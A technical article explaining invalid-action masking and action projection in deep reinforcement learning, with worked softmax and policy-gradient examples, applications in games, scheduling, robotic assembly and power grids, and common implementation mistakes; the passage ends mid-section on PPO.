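# Action projection layers and invalid-action masking in deep reinforcement learning

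## Ways to stop a learning agent from taking a forbidden action

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many tasks forbid some actions at certain moments because they would break the rules of a game, overheat a server hall or drive a robot arm into a wall. Invalid-action masking and action projection keep such actions from reaching the environment by placing a small piece of code, a *filter*, between the agent's neural network and the environment. Whatever the network outputs, the filter lets only actions the designer has allowed take effect.

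### States, actions, rewards and the policy

Learning proceeds in steps. At each step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation such as the positions of all units on a game map or the joint angles of a robot, and responds with an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and sends back a *reward*, a number that scores what has just happened. The agent's goal is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, in which later rewards usually count for less:

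$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1.

The *policy* is the function that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network whose adjustable weights form a parameter vector, $\theta$. Many algorithms also train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate future reward. These are called "actor-critic" algorithms, and the policy network is the "actor". A critic may estimate the value of a state, $V(s)$, or the value of an action in a state, $Q(s,a)$. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, defines $Q(s,a)$ as the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and follows its policy from then on. The action $a$ need not be one the policy would have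 chosen.

Action spaces come in two kinds, and the difference decides which filters are practical. A *discrete* action space is a finite list, such as the moves in a board game. The network outputs one score (a "logit") for each action on the list, and the softmax function turns the scores $l_1, l_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses an example with four actions that all score 1.0, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. Raising one score to 2.0 would increase that action's probability to about 0.48 and reduce the others to about 0.17 each. The agent draws an action at random according to these probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which is always positive, so by itself it gives every action some chance of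 being chosen, however low its score.

In a *continuous* action space, an action is a vector of real numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints or the temperature settings of a cooling plant. There are infinitely many such vectors, so the network cannot score each one. A deterministic policy outputs the vector directly, $a = \mu_\theta(s)$. A Gaussian policy outputs a mean and adds random noise, $a = \mu_\theta(s) + \sigma \odot z$, where $z$ is a vector of standard normal noise, $\sigma$ sets the spread for each component and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Because the normal distribution is unbounded, a Gaussian policy can produce a value outside any bounded range, even when its mean is well inside.

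### The policy gradient

Training changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return, $J(\theta)$. That direction is the *policy gradient*. For policies that draw their actions at random, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a theorem that later authors usually write as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^{\pi}(s,a) \,\big]$$

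$\nabla_\theta$ is the vector of derivatives with respect to each parameter. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states $s$ the agent visits, with later states discounted, and the actions $a$ it draws there. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of drawing $a$ in $s$ (a probability density if actions are continuous). $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the true value of that action under the current policy. This value is unknown, so algorithms use the return the agent received or the critic's estimate instead. The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the drawn action more likely, and the second scales that direction, reversing it when the value is negative. In the four-action example, if the agent draws the first action and receives a return of 1, the gradient with respect to the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the first score and lowers the rest.

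A deterministic policy has no probabilities to raise or lower. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that it has a gradient all the same:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu_\theta}\big[\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \,\big]$$

The average now runs over visited states only. The matrix $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)$ contains the derivative of each component of the action with respect to each parameter, and $\nabla_a Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the slope of the action's value with respect to the action, taken at the policy's output. The chain rule combines them, so if slightly cooler water would increase the value, the parameters change so that the network outputs a slightly lower water temperature. The critic has to supply that slope, and a filter that alters the action on its way to the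 environment can distort or erase it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, notes that a deterministic policy does not explore, so it has to learn from data that some other behaviour generates. In practice, that behaviour often consists of the policy's own actions with noise added, and the noise can push an action past a limit that the original action would have stayed within.

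### Why a penalty does not prevent violations

The simplest way to discourage forbidden actions is to change the reward and leave the action space alone. Huang and Ontañón call this approach an invalid action penalty. The environment adds a number $r_{\text{invalid}} \le 0$ to the reward each time the agent issues an invalid action, and the agent should learn from the reward to avoid such actions.

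An agent can learn from a penalty only after taking the forbidden action. The penalty enters the policy gradient only through the action's value, and the agent has no evidence about that value until it has taken the action and received the penalty. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal et al., 2018) argues that, in physical systems, however carefully a designer shapes the reward, the agent has to break the constraints often enough for the bad outcomes to affect its estimates.

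The four-action example shows how slow this can be. Suppose the third action is forbidden and carries a penalty of −1, while the other three give zero reward. As long as the agent draws only permitted actions, the return and the gradient are zero and the policy does not change. The first draw of the forbidden action produces the gradient (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25), and a step of size 1 along it cuts the action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.11. By then the agent has committed one violation, and at the new rate it will commit another after about nine draws. A larger penalty lowers the probability faster but cannot prevent the first violation, and softmax never brings the probability to zero. Even with a probability of one in a thousand per step, the agent would commit about a thousand violations over a million steps.

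This sketch leaves out generalization. A neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so the agent does not have to break every rule in every state, though it still commits the first violations. Generalization may also cause penalties to teach the network to avoid an action in states where it is valid and needed. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simplified class of policies in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*.

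For many projects, training in a simulator is enough to prevent harm during training, but the trained policy may still be unsafe when deployed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022), a survey of filters with hard guarantees, points out that even a policy trained with a correct reward function has no safety guarantee, because it may meet states unlike those it trained on. The survey also notes that penalties and other soft constraints need no explicit model of the environment, which makes them attractive where unsafe actions do no major damage.

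How much the argument matters therefore depends on how much harm a violation does. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that choosing an unavailable action in the strategy game StarCraft II results in no action, so relying on a penalty there wastes time steps. On a cooling system or a robot, even a single violation may be unacceptable.

### Masking, projection and replacement

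A filter depends on the *allowed set*, the actions that the designer permits in the current state for reasons of validity, relevance or safety, rather than on the agent's experience of violations. The *proposed action* is the one the policy outputs, and the *executed action* is the one that reaches the environment. Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by how they get from the proposed action to the executed one, and this section uses their names for the three categories.

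**Masking** removes forbidden actions from the policy's options before the agent samples one. In *Two-Bridge* (2026), a benchmark built on StarCraft II, each soldier can wait, move in one of eight directions or attack one of the living enemies, and the mask allows attacking only when enemies are present. If no enemy is present and the policy assigns probabilities of 0.2 to waiting, 0.5 to moving and 0.3 to attacking, the mask sets the probability of attacking to zero and rescales waiting to 0.29 and moving to 0.71 so that they sum to one. The agent then samples from these probabilities, so it never proposes a forbidden action that would need correcting.

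**Projection** lets the policy output any action and then replaces a forbidden one with the closest action in the allowed set $A(s)$:

$$a^{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{a' \in A(s)} \lVert a' - a^{\text{proposed}} \rVert$$

Projection leaves an allowed action unchanged and replaces a forbidden one with the closest allowed action. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent's actions include setting a chilled-water temperature between 42 and 52 °F and a cooling-tower temperature between 40 and 100 °F. If a network proposed 55 °F for the water and 80 °F for the tower, projection onto these ranges would change the water setting to 52 °F and leave the tower at 80 °F. With the same tower setting, water proposals of 53 or 60 °F would also become 52 °F and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe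 Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and it causes most of the problems that projection creates for learning.

**Replacement** swaps a forbidden proposal for an allowed action that need not be close to it. The substitute may be a random draw from the allowed set or a fixed fallback. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) describes a fallback for data-center cooling, which is to run the fans and water flow very high. This is expensive, but it generally keeps the cold air at or below its temperature limit. A replacement filter would use that setting no matter how far the proposal was from the allowed set.

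Masking, replacement and projection require different information about actions. Masking a list of actions requires checking whether each one is allowed in the current state. Replacement with a fixed fallback requires checking only the action the policy proposed, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible form of replacement when computing the allowed set would take too long. Projection requires a distance between actions. Temperatures and torques have one, but a list of game commands often does not. For example, it is hard to say whether "harvest" is closer to "attack" or to "build". This is largely why masking developed mainly for discrete actions and projection for continuous ones, although Krasowski and colleagues also proposed a form of masking for continuous actions.

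A *formal shield* is a filter that engineers compute from a model of the environment and a written specification. It comes with a proof that, if the model is right, the specification will hold at every later step. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the necessary knowledge of the environment is seldom available in practice. Because the proof covers future steps, a shield also forbids actions that do no immediate harm but make a later violation unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

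### Where the techniques came from

Masking spread through game-playing agents with very long lists of actions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent for the team game Dota 2. It had up to 30 primary actions, which made as many as 1,837,080 combinations once their parameters were included. In its games against the professional team OG, however, an average of 8.1 primary actions were available at each step. The developers wrote simple filters by hand to check, for example, whether a valid target was nearby or whether an ability was still recharging, and offered the network only the actions that passed. Such checks are easy to write because the programmer knows the rules of the game, as *Gym-μRTS* (2021) points out for its own, much smaller strategy game. Early papers gave the technique only a few sentences, and Huang and Ontañón wrote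 their paper on it partly because they could find no full description or theoretical justification. By 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues called masking standard practice across strategy games, combinatorial optimization and robotics.

Projection originated in work on machines with physical limits. Dalal and colleagues had in mind data centers whose temperatures and pressures must stay below thresholds, robots with bounded joint angles and torques, and vehicles that must keep their distance from obstacles. They added the projection to the policy network as a final layer, called the *safety layer*. Physical plants can also have many possible actions. The commercial cooling system of 2022 had on the order of ten million candidate actions before any constraints were applied, even with only four values for each continuous setting.

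The builder of a filter for either kind of system first defines the allowed set, because even well-written code will enforce a wrong set. The builder then implements the mask or projection and checks whether the learning algorithm needs to change. A filter that changes actions also changes what the policy gradient measures, and projection in particular may need an added penalty or a different update rule. Knowing what changes each method requires, the builder can compare the methods on benchmarks, choose one, and then establish what the finished filter guarantees and how far that falls short of a formal shield.

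## Writing down which actions are allowed in games and industrial control

The builder of a filter starts with a function that takes the current state and returns the actions allowed in it. For a finite list of actions $A$, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, define a mask $m(a,s)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is allowed in state $s$ and 0 if it is not. The allowed set is then

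$$A(s) = \{\, a \in A \mid m(a,s) = 1 \,\}$$

The policy network has a fixed number of outputs, so it cannot remove an action when the state changes. Instead, the program evaluates $m$ for every action at every step and passes the policy a vector of zeros and ones. The code is often short, and most of the work is deciding which actions should get a one.

### Impossible, pointless and dangerous actions

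Designers exclude an action because the environment cannot carry it out, because it would not help with the task, or because it could cause harm. Labels for these reasons vary between papers. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) uses "irrelevant" for all three, while Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid only if it is both possible and safe. Keeping the reasons separate helps because a mistake in the mask has different consequences in each case.

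An *invalid* action is impossible under the rules, such as buying an item without enough gold. Because the rules determine which actions are invalid, a mask can block exactly those actions. If the mask allows an invalid action and the agent chooses it, the environment usually ignores the action and the agent wastes a step. A mask that blocks a valid action may remove the only move that completes the task.

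An *irrelevant* action is possible but pointless, such as switching off the air conditioning to save power when demand is already low. Excluding it is a matter of judgement. Leaving it in slows learning, but removing a useful action by mistake limits how good the policy can become, regardless of how long it is trained.

An *unsafe* action is possible and may even earn a reward, but it could damage something. Allowing even one may be unacceptable, so designers tend to exclude doubtful actions too. If they exclude too many, the agent performs worse than it could and may reach a state with no allowed actions.

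### Games, where the rules already exist in code

The program that runs a game already works out which moves are legal, so it can often supply the mask. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released a research interface to the strategy game *StarCraft II* with about 300 action functions. Each function takes arguments, such as a point on the screen, which makes roughly $10^8$ possible actions. At every step, the interface gives the agent a list of the available functions. For example, "Move" is on the list only if the player has selected a unit. Choosing a function not on the list counts as an error.

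*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used this game in 2020 to separate invalid actions from irrelevant ones. One version of the agent could choose any action, another had a mask that removed unavailable actions, and a third had only the actions the task required. Removing unavailable actions was crucial on one of the small test tasks, in which the agent has to build soldiers.

Vinyals and colleagues masked invalid functions but not invalid arguments, so their agents could still combine a legal command with an unsuitable target. *Gym-μRTS* tested how much this matters in a smaller strategy game. Masking only the action type had little effect, while also masking the parameters considerably improved performance. Most of the invalid choices can be in the parameters. In Huang and Ontañón's experiments, the agent selected a unit by picking its map square. On the largest map, usually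 only two of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could command, so a random pick was valid about 0.35% of the time.

Parameters also account for most of the 1,837,080 actions in Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the 30 primary actions by 4 delays, 189 possible target units and 81 positions around a target. The hand-written filters let through many invalid combinations of parameters, which the game treated as doing nothing. When the developers counted the available actions in two matches, the average for a hero (the character a player controls) ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, or 0.4% to 4.4% of the nominal total.

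The Dota 2 developers also used fixed scripts, rather than the agent, to buy most items, steer the courier that delivers them and choose which abilities to improve. These actions were all possible in the game, and the developers believed the agent could have played better if it controlled them. They kept the scripts because the agent had already reached superhuman strength.

For Honor of Kings, a multiplayer battle arena game, the mask was based on the knowledge of experienced players. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed moves into obstacles, skills that were still recharging, actions that an enemy's skill had temporarily disabled, and actions that a particular hero or item did not permit. They then trained one hero with and without the mask. The mask cut training time from 80 hours to 65 but did not produce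 a stronger player, as the masked agent won 50.5% of its games against the unmasked one. Researchers no longer have to write these rules themselves, because the game's research environment comes with two masks, as *Hokoff* (2024) describes.

### Generating a mask from preconditions

Where no game engine supplies a list, the builder can write one rule per action. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the state as a set of symbolic facts, such as having five pieces of wood or standing on a staircase. Each action has preconditions, and the program allows the action only if the current facts satisfy them:

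```
descend    requires  on(staircase)
open_door  requires  adjacent(closed_door)
```

If the agent stands next to a closed door, the facts include `adjacent(closed_door)` but not `on(staircase)`, so the mask contains a 1 for `open_door` and a 0 for `descend`. After the agent walks to the stairs, the two values swap. Safety rules fit the same format, so a step north can require that the square to the north is not lava.

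With this rule, the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error that descending requires stairs, but it must still learn when descending is wise, because the rule allows it on every staircase, however weak the character is. Each rule concerns one action, so a developer can read and test the rules one at a time.

Applying a rule about which actions are allowed requires facts about the current state. In a simulator, the program can read these facts from memory even if the policy receives only an image. On a physical robot, a sensor or trained detector has to detect conditions such as a nearby closed door, and its errors become errors in the mask. If nobody can state the rule, engineers can instead fit a model of the constraint to logged data.

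### Scheduling, where staff know more than the rules

In operations research, which studies problems such as production planning, people often know which legal actions are bad. Stappert and colleagues used three simulated problems to test masks that encode this knowledge.

In one study of a paint shop, cars arrive in a random order of colours, and the agent stores and retrieves them from a set of parallel lanes so that the painters change colour less often. A basic mask forbids storing a car in a full lane or retrieving one from an empty lane. Two more masks force a provably optimal move whenever one is available. One makes the agent retrieve a car that matches the current paint, and the other makes it store a matching new arrival in an empty lane, from which the car can leave at the next step. The last mask makes the agent store a car directly behind one of the same colour, a rule of thumb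 that the researchers could not prove optimal.

They tested the agents on ten random sequences of 100 cars for each buffer size. With eight lanes of eight places, the agent with all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as the agent with none. With two lanes of two places, the masks made almost no difference. Masks also sped up learning. On a medium-sized buffer, the unmasked agent needed 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward, while the agent with only the basic mask earned one from the first episode. The number of colour changes is the fairer comparison, because part of the gap in reward comes from a 10-point penalty for each invalid move, which the masked agent could not make.

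In the second problem, the agent succeeded only with a mask that removed irrelevant actions. A company must keep its electricity use below 1.24 units all day and may switch off the air conditioning for at most three 15-minute periods. An untrained agent that switches it off half of the time uses up all three periods in about an hour and a half, so it rarely has one left for the peak. It also receives no reward until the end of the day, which makes it hard to learn what went wrong. The mask allowed the agent to switch off the air conditioning only if the forecast for the next period reached a threshold.

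Without a mask, or with a threshold of 0.6 or lower, the trained agent failed on all 100 test days. With a threshold of 1.2, it succeeded on all of them when the forecasts were perfect, and on 34 when they were noisiest. Every day had the same underlying load curve, so the experiment did not test how well the threshold would work on a different one.

### Robotic assembly, where the mask calculates physics

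Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Aware Combinatorial Assembly Sequence Planning using Data-free Action Masking*, trained an agent to build Lego structures. At each step it chooses a brick, a position and an orientation, which can amount to more than a million actions. Their mask allows a placement only if it passes five checks:

- The brick lies inside the target shape.
- It does not overlap a brick already in place.
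- The inventory still contains a brick of that type.
- The space directly above or below it is free, so that someone can press it into place.
- The structure will stand once the brick is in place.

The last check, which takes the most work, calculates how forces spread through the structure, gives each brick a stress score between 0 and 1, and rejects the placement if any score reaches 1. The researchers derived this calculation from mechanics because they knew of no simulator that models Lego connections reliably. For robot assembly, they added a check that the arms have enough room and that the structure can withstand the arms' push.

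They compared the full mask with weaker ones on 280 shapes and checked by hand whether the planned sequences could be built. The table gives the share of shapes each agent completed.

| Mask used in training and testing | 10 hand-made shapes | 150 generated shapes | 100 shapes from a public dataset | 20 hard shapes from that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (violations penalized) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
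| Shape, overlap and inventory | 0% | 22.7% | 18% | 0% |
| The same plus room to insert | 0% | 26.7% | 34% | 0% |
| The same plus a simple stability rule | 30% | 92.7% | 80% | 70% |
| The same with calculated stability | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple stability rule treats a structure as stable if every brick has a connected path to the ground. This is a common rule of thumb, but some structures that satisfy it still collapse. All the masked agents reached the full reward during training because each one satisfied its own mask, so a missing or weak check could not be detected from the reward.

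The full mask took about 0.2 seconds to compute at each step, and longer for larger structures, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the weaker masks. It accounted for 60–70% of the total computing time. Developers who need decisions many times a second may have to accept a weaker mask and find out where it fails.

### Power grids, where the mask covers only part of the danger

Grid operators can switch lines, adjust generators and reroute power within substations. Recent masks for these actions mostly reflect what the equipment can do. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) lists the actions that Grid2Op, a widely used simulator, treats as illegal, such as changing a line that does not exist, is under maintenance or was changed too recently by the agent. *Dual-Head Physics-Informed Graph Decision Transformer for Distribution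 System Restoration* (2025) computes a mask from the map of connections in a network recovering from an outage. The mask removes actions that would create a loop or return to a section that already has power.

These rules alone do not prevent an overload. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk, 2026) lets an agent change a generator's output by up to 50 megawatts at a time, within the generator's limits, and keeps voltage settings between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value. The agent can still choose an action that overloads a line, but doing so lowers its reward. The trained agent caused negligible overloads on a small test grid, though the allowed set does not guarantee this.

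Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, take overloads into account when narrowing the choice of actions. On a grid with 36 substations, their agent has a library of 66,978 actions. A mask first removes the infeasible ones. A separate neural network then predicts how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each remaining action, and the program keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predictions.

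The agent earned an average reward of about 150,000, against 120,500 for an agent trained with the same algorithm but without the predictions. A program that simulated the candidate actions one step ahead before choosing earned 158,500, but took about 200 times as long per decision. The predictions also adjusted the policy's scores for the 512 actions, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the shortlist. The shortlist can also exclude a good action if the network overestimates its danger.

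### Testing for the two kinds of mistake

A mask can mistakenly allow a bad action, which shows up when the agent takes it. It can also forbid a good action, and that mistake does not appear in the training data because the agent never tries the action.

If the simulator can save and restore its state, the builder can check an invalid-action mask for two kinds of mistake by collecting a sample of states and trying every action in each one on a copy of the simulation. An allowed action that the simulator rejects is a leak, and a forbidden action that it carries out normally is an unnecessary restriction. Some leaks are harmless. Huang and Ontañón left part of the action unmasked for simplicity, so their agent could still choose wrong parameters, but this did little harm in a game.

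Unsafe actions need a stricter test, because the simulator may rest on the same wrong assumption as the mask. The Lego agent with the simple stability rule would have passed any test that defined stability the same way. Only a check against real physics exposed the failures. Harm may also take several steps to appear, so the builder has to keep the simulation running after each action.

When a mask is based on judgement, the builder cannot use the simulator to check whether a forbidden action was good. The builder can instead replay the decisions of experienced operators, or of an exact solver on small problems, and look at every decision the mask would have blocked. The builder can also train a second agent with a looser mask and compare the results.

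In Stappert and colleagues' third problem, an agent orders stock for a warehouse. Their two masks kept its orders near or above the amount suggested by a standard formula, which comes closer to optimal as lost sales become more expensive. When a lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, and deliveries took a random time to arrive, the masks reduced the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 and 8.11. When a lost sale cost the same as storage, they raised it from 3.27 to 3.56 and 3.79. A mask of this kind therefore needs retesting whenever costs change.

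Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a mask. If one state in a hundred has a staircase, a mask that always forbids `descend` is right about that action 99% of the time, but the agent can never leave the first floor. Zabounidis and colleagues measured a related effect with networks that predict the mask. One training method gave every action the same importance, and the other gave more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, agents trained with the first method scored 45.0 with the true mask and 21.2 with the predicted one. Agents trained with the second scored 48.8 and 43.2. It therefore helps to count errors separately for each action, starting with actions that are rarely possible but necessary.

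How to treat a doubtful action also depends on the consequences of wrongly allowing or forbidding it. It is reasonable to allow an action that the environment would at worst ignore, and to forbid one that might break something.

### When no action is allowed

A program should check that at least one action is allowed before it samples, because the usual code fails when the mask contains only zeros. Huang and Ontañón block an action by replacing its score with a large negative number. If the program does this to all four actions in a list, their scores are equal, so softmax gives each one a probability of 0.25 and the agent takes a forbidden action without any warning. If the program uses negative infinity instead, softmax divides zero by zero and returns no usable probabilities.

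The simplest remedy is an action that is always allowed. The Dota 2 agent can always do nothing, and Dogoulis and Cordy's action library includes the same option. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, gave their agent a do-nothing action because operators should disconnect a line only if they are confident it will help. If the agent tries to disconnect a line that is already out, the program does nothing instead and applies a small penalty.

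Doing nothing is a suitable fallback only if it is safe. On an overloaded grid, waiting can let a failure spread, and a moving vehicle that receives no new command keeps moving. For such systems, engineers have to choose a different fallback in advance, such as braking or running the cooling at full power, and test it in the states where the agent is likely to need it.

Sometimes a mask allows no actions because the mask itself is faulty. One of the warehouse masks allows only orders within 10 units of the amount given by a formula, which is the target stock level minus everything in stock or on its way. With a target of 18 and 40 units already in the warehouse, the formula gives −22 units. Orders can't be negative, so none is within 10 units of that. The obvious action is to order nothing, and the rule should explicitly allow it. An agent that follows the mask cannot reach this state by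 ordering, but a real warehouse could start in it.

Combining masks can also leave no allowed actions. In the paint shop, for example, one mask may allow only retrieving a car while another allows only storing one. Stappert and colleagues rank such masks, and the program applies the lower-ranked one only if the higher-ranked one forbids no actions.

In other cases the set is empty because the agent has reached a dead end. When Liu and colleagues used their full mask with a search program instead of the trained policy, every planned step was physically valid, but the program completed only 40% of the hand-made shapes. In most of the others, it reached a point where it could not place any brick. A filter that checks only the next step can lead to such states. A simulator can end the episode and count it as a failure, so that the agent learns to avoid the moves that led there. A program running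 a real machine should switch to the fallback, alert an operator and record the state so that the builder can add it to the test set.

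## Masking forbidden choices in a discrete action space

Given a rule for which actions are allowed, masking the others takes one extra line in the code that turns scores into probabilities. Training must use the same probabilities as sampling, which takes some bookkeeping. Mistakes here are hard to notice because the agent still takes only allowed actions.

### The masked softmax

The procedure has six steps:

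1. The policy network receives the state and returns a score $l_i$ for every action, allowed or not.
2. The program computes the mask and replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number $M$. Huang and Ontañón use $-10^8$.
3. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The agent samples an action from these probabilities and sends it to the environment.
5. The program stores the state, the action, its probability, the reward and the mask.
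6. For the update, the program recomputes the scores with the current weights, applies the stored mask again and differentiates the logarithm of the masked probability.

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and $e^{-10^8}$ is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The result is therefore the same as in the formula that Zabounidis and colleagues give for a masked policy:

$$\pi'_\theta(a_i \mid s) = \frac{m(a_i,s)\, e^{l_i}}{\sum_j m(a_j,s)\, e^{l_j}}$$

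Here $m$ is the mask of ones and zeros. It does not change how likely one allowed action is relative to another.

In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions all score 1.0 and the third is forbidden. Softmax of $(1, 1, -10^8, 1)$ gives probabilities of (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33). Suppose the agent draws the first action and receives a return of 1. For the drawn action $a_k$, the derivative with respect to the score of an allowed action $a_i$ is

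$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'_\theta(a_k \mid s)}{\partial l_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=k] - \pi'_\theta(a_i \mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ is 1 if $a_i$ is the drawn action and 0 otherwise. The gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), whereas without a mask it would be (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The third entry is zero because the program has overwritten the third score with a constant, so a small change in that score has no effect on the probabilities. In a neural network the score may still drift, because it shares weights with the others.

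Small departures from step 2 produce code that runs but masks wrongly:

| Mistake | Result in the four-action example |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the scores by the mask | The forbidden action gets a score of 0, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.11. If the allowed scores were negative, it would be the most likely action. |
| Reading the mask backwards, with 1 meaning forbidden | The agent takes the third action every time. |
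| Using the mask from the previous step | The agent takes forbidden actions when the allowed set has just changed. |
| Setting the forbidden probability to zero after softmax without rescaling the rest | The remaining probabilities add up to 0.75. Some sampling functions rescale them silently, so the agent behaves correctly, but the program stores a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.33. |

A check that recomputes the set of allowed actions just before each action reaches the environment will catch the first three but not the last, because in that case the executed action is always allowed.

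### What Huang and Ontañón proved

The policy gradient theorem applies to the policy that draws the actions. Because the mask comes from code outside the network, it is not obvious that the theorem still holds. Huang and Ontañón's proposition states that the gradient computed in step 6 is the true policy gradient of the masked policy $\pi'_\theta$. Their proof treats the mask as a function inside the policy, applied to the network's scores before softmax:

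- In a given state, the mask either returns a score unchanged or returns the constant $M$.
- Both operations are differentiable, and the state alone determines which one applies to each score.
- Softmax is differentiable too, so the probability of every action has a derivative with respect to $\theta$.
- This is the condition that the policy gradient theorem requires, so the theorem applies to $\pi'_\theta$.

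The argument depends on the mask staying fixed while the weights change. It would not apply to a mask that keeps, say, the 20 highest-scoring actions, because a small change in the weights could move an action in or out of the set.

Huang and Ontañón's proposition concerns the direction of a single update. It does not show that training converges, that masking speeds up training, or that a good policy is still possible under the mask. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) credit Huang and Ontañón with showing that masking preserves the convergence of policy gradient methods, which is more than Huang and Ontañón proved. Zabounidis and colleagues more accurately describe the result as a proof that the gradient is correct.

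*Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence for a more general problem, in which the available actions vary at random, for example because a road is closed or a robot's actuator has failed. The gradient of the expected return tends to zero with probability one if the policy is differentiable, the gradient changes smoothly with the weights, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A mask determined by the state is the special case in which each state always has the same set of available actions. The gradient can be zero at a local optimum, so the agent may not find the best policy. The proof covers plain gradient ascent, not the modified updates that most deep reinforcement learning programs use.

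### Sampling with the mask but updating without it

Suppose the program samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking. In the example, the agent draws the first, second or fourth action, each with probability 1/3, and the update uses the unmasked gradient. If every action returns 1, no allowed action is better than another, so the average update should be zero. With the correct gradient it is. With the faulty one, the average is

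$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25) + (-0.25, 0.75, -0.25, -0.25) + (-0.25, -0.25, -0.25, 0.75)\big] = (0.083,\ 0.083,\ -0.25,\ 0.083)$$

The update lowers the score of an action the agent never took. This does no harm in the current state, where the mask overrides the score, but because the network shares weights across states, the update can also lower the action's score in states where it is allowed and useful.

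If every action returns −1, the signs reverse and the forbidden action's score rises. The average change in that score is proportional to the action's unmasked probability, so a falling score slows as it falls and a rising score accelerates. Because of this fault, adding a constant to all returns changes what the agent learns, although on average it should make no difference.

In their 2020 experiments on a small strategy game, Huang and Ontañón found that the faulty version could still earn high rewards. On the smallest map it earned 59.6 per episode, compared with 40 for the correct version, because it learned to cross the map and harvest more resources. But the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its successive policies, which measures how much the action probabilities change, was far higher than with correct masking. Its learning also slowed more as the maps grew. It needed 12% of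 the training steps to solve the task on the smallest map and 49% on the largest, while the correct version needed 9% and 18%. Someone who monitors only the reward on a small test problem could therefore miss the error until they train on a larger one.

### Storing the mask in PPO

Huang and Ontañón trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm that collects a batch of steps and then updates the policy on that batch several times. After the first update, the current policy differs from the one that collected the data. PPO compares the two through the ratio

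$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}\big)$$

The advantage $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The clip function limits the ratio to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the policy further in a single update doesn't improve the objective.

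If the program samples with a mask but does not store it, the two probabilities in the ratio belong to different policies. In the four-action example, the old probability is 1/3 and the recomputed one is 1/4, so the ratio is 0.75 before any learning has taken place. What happens next depends on the advantage:

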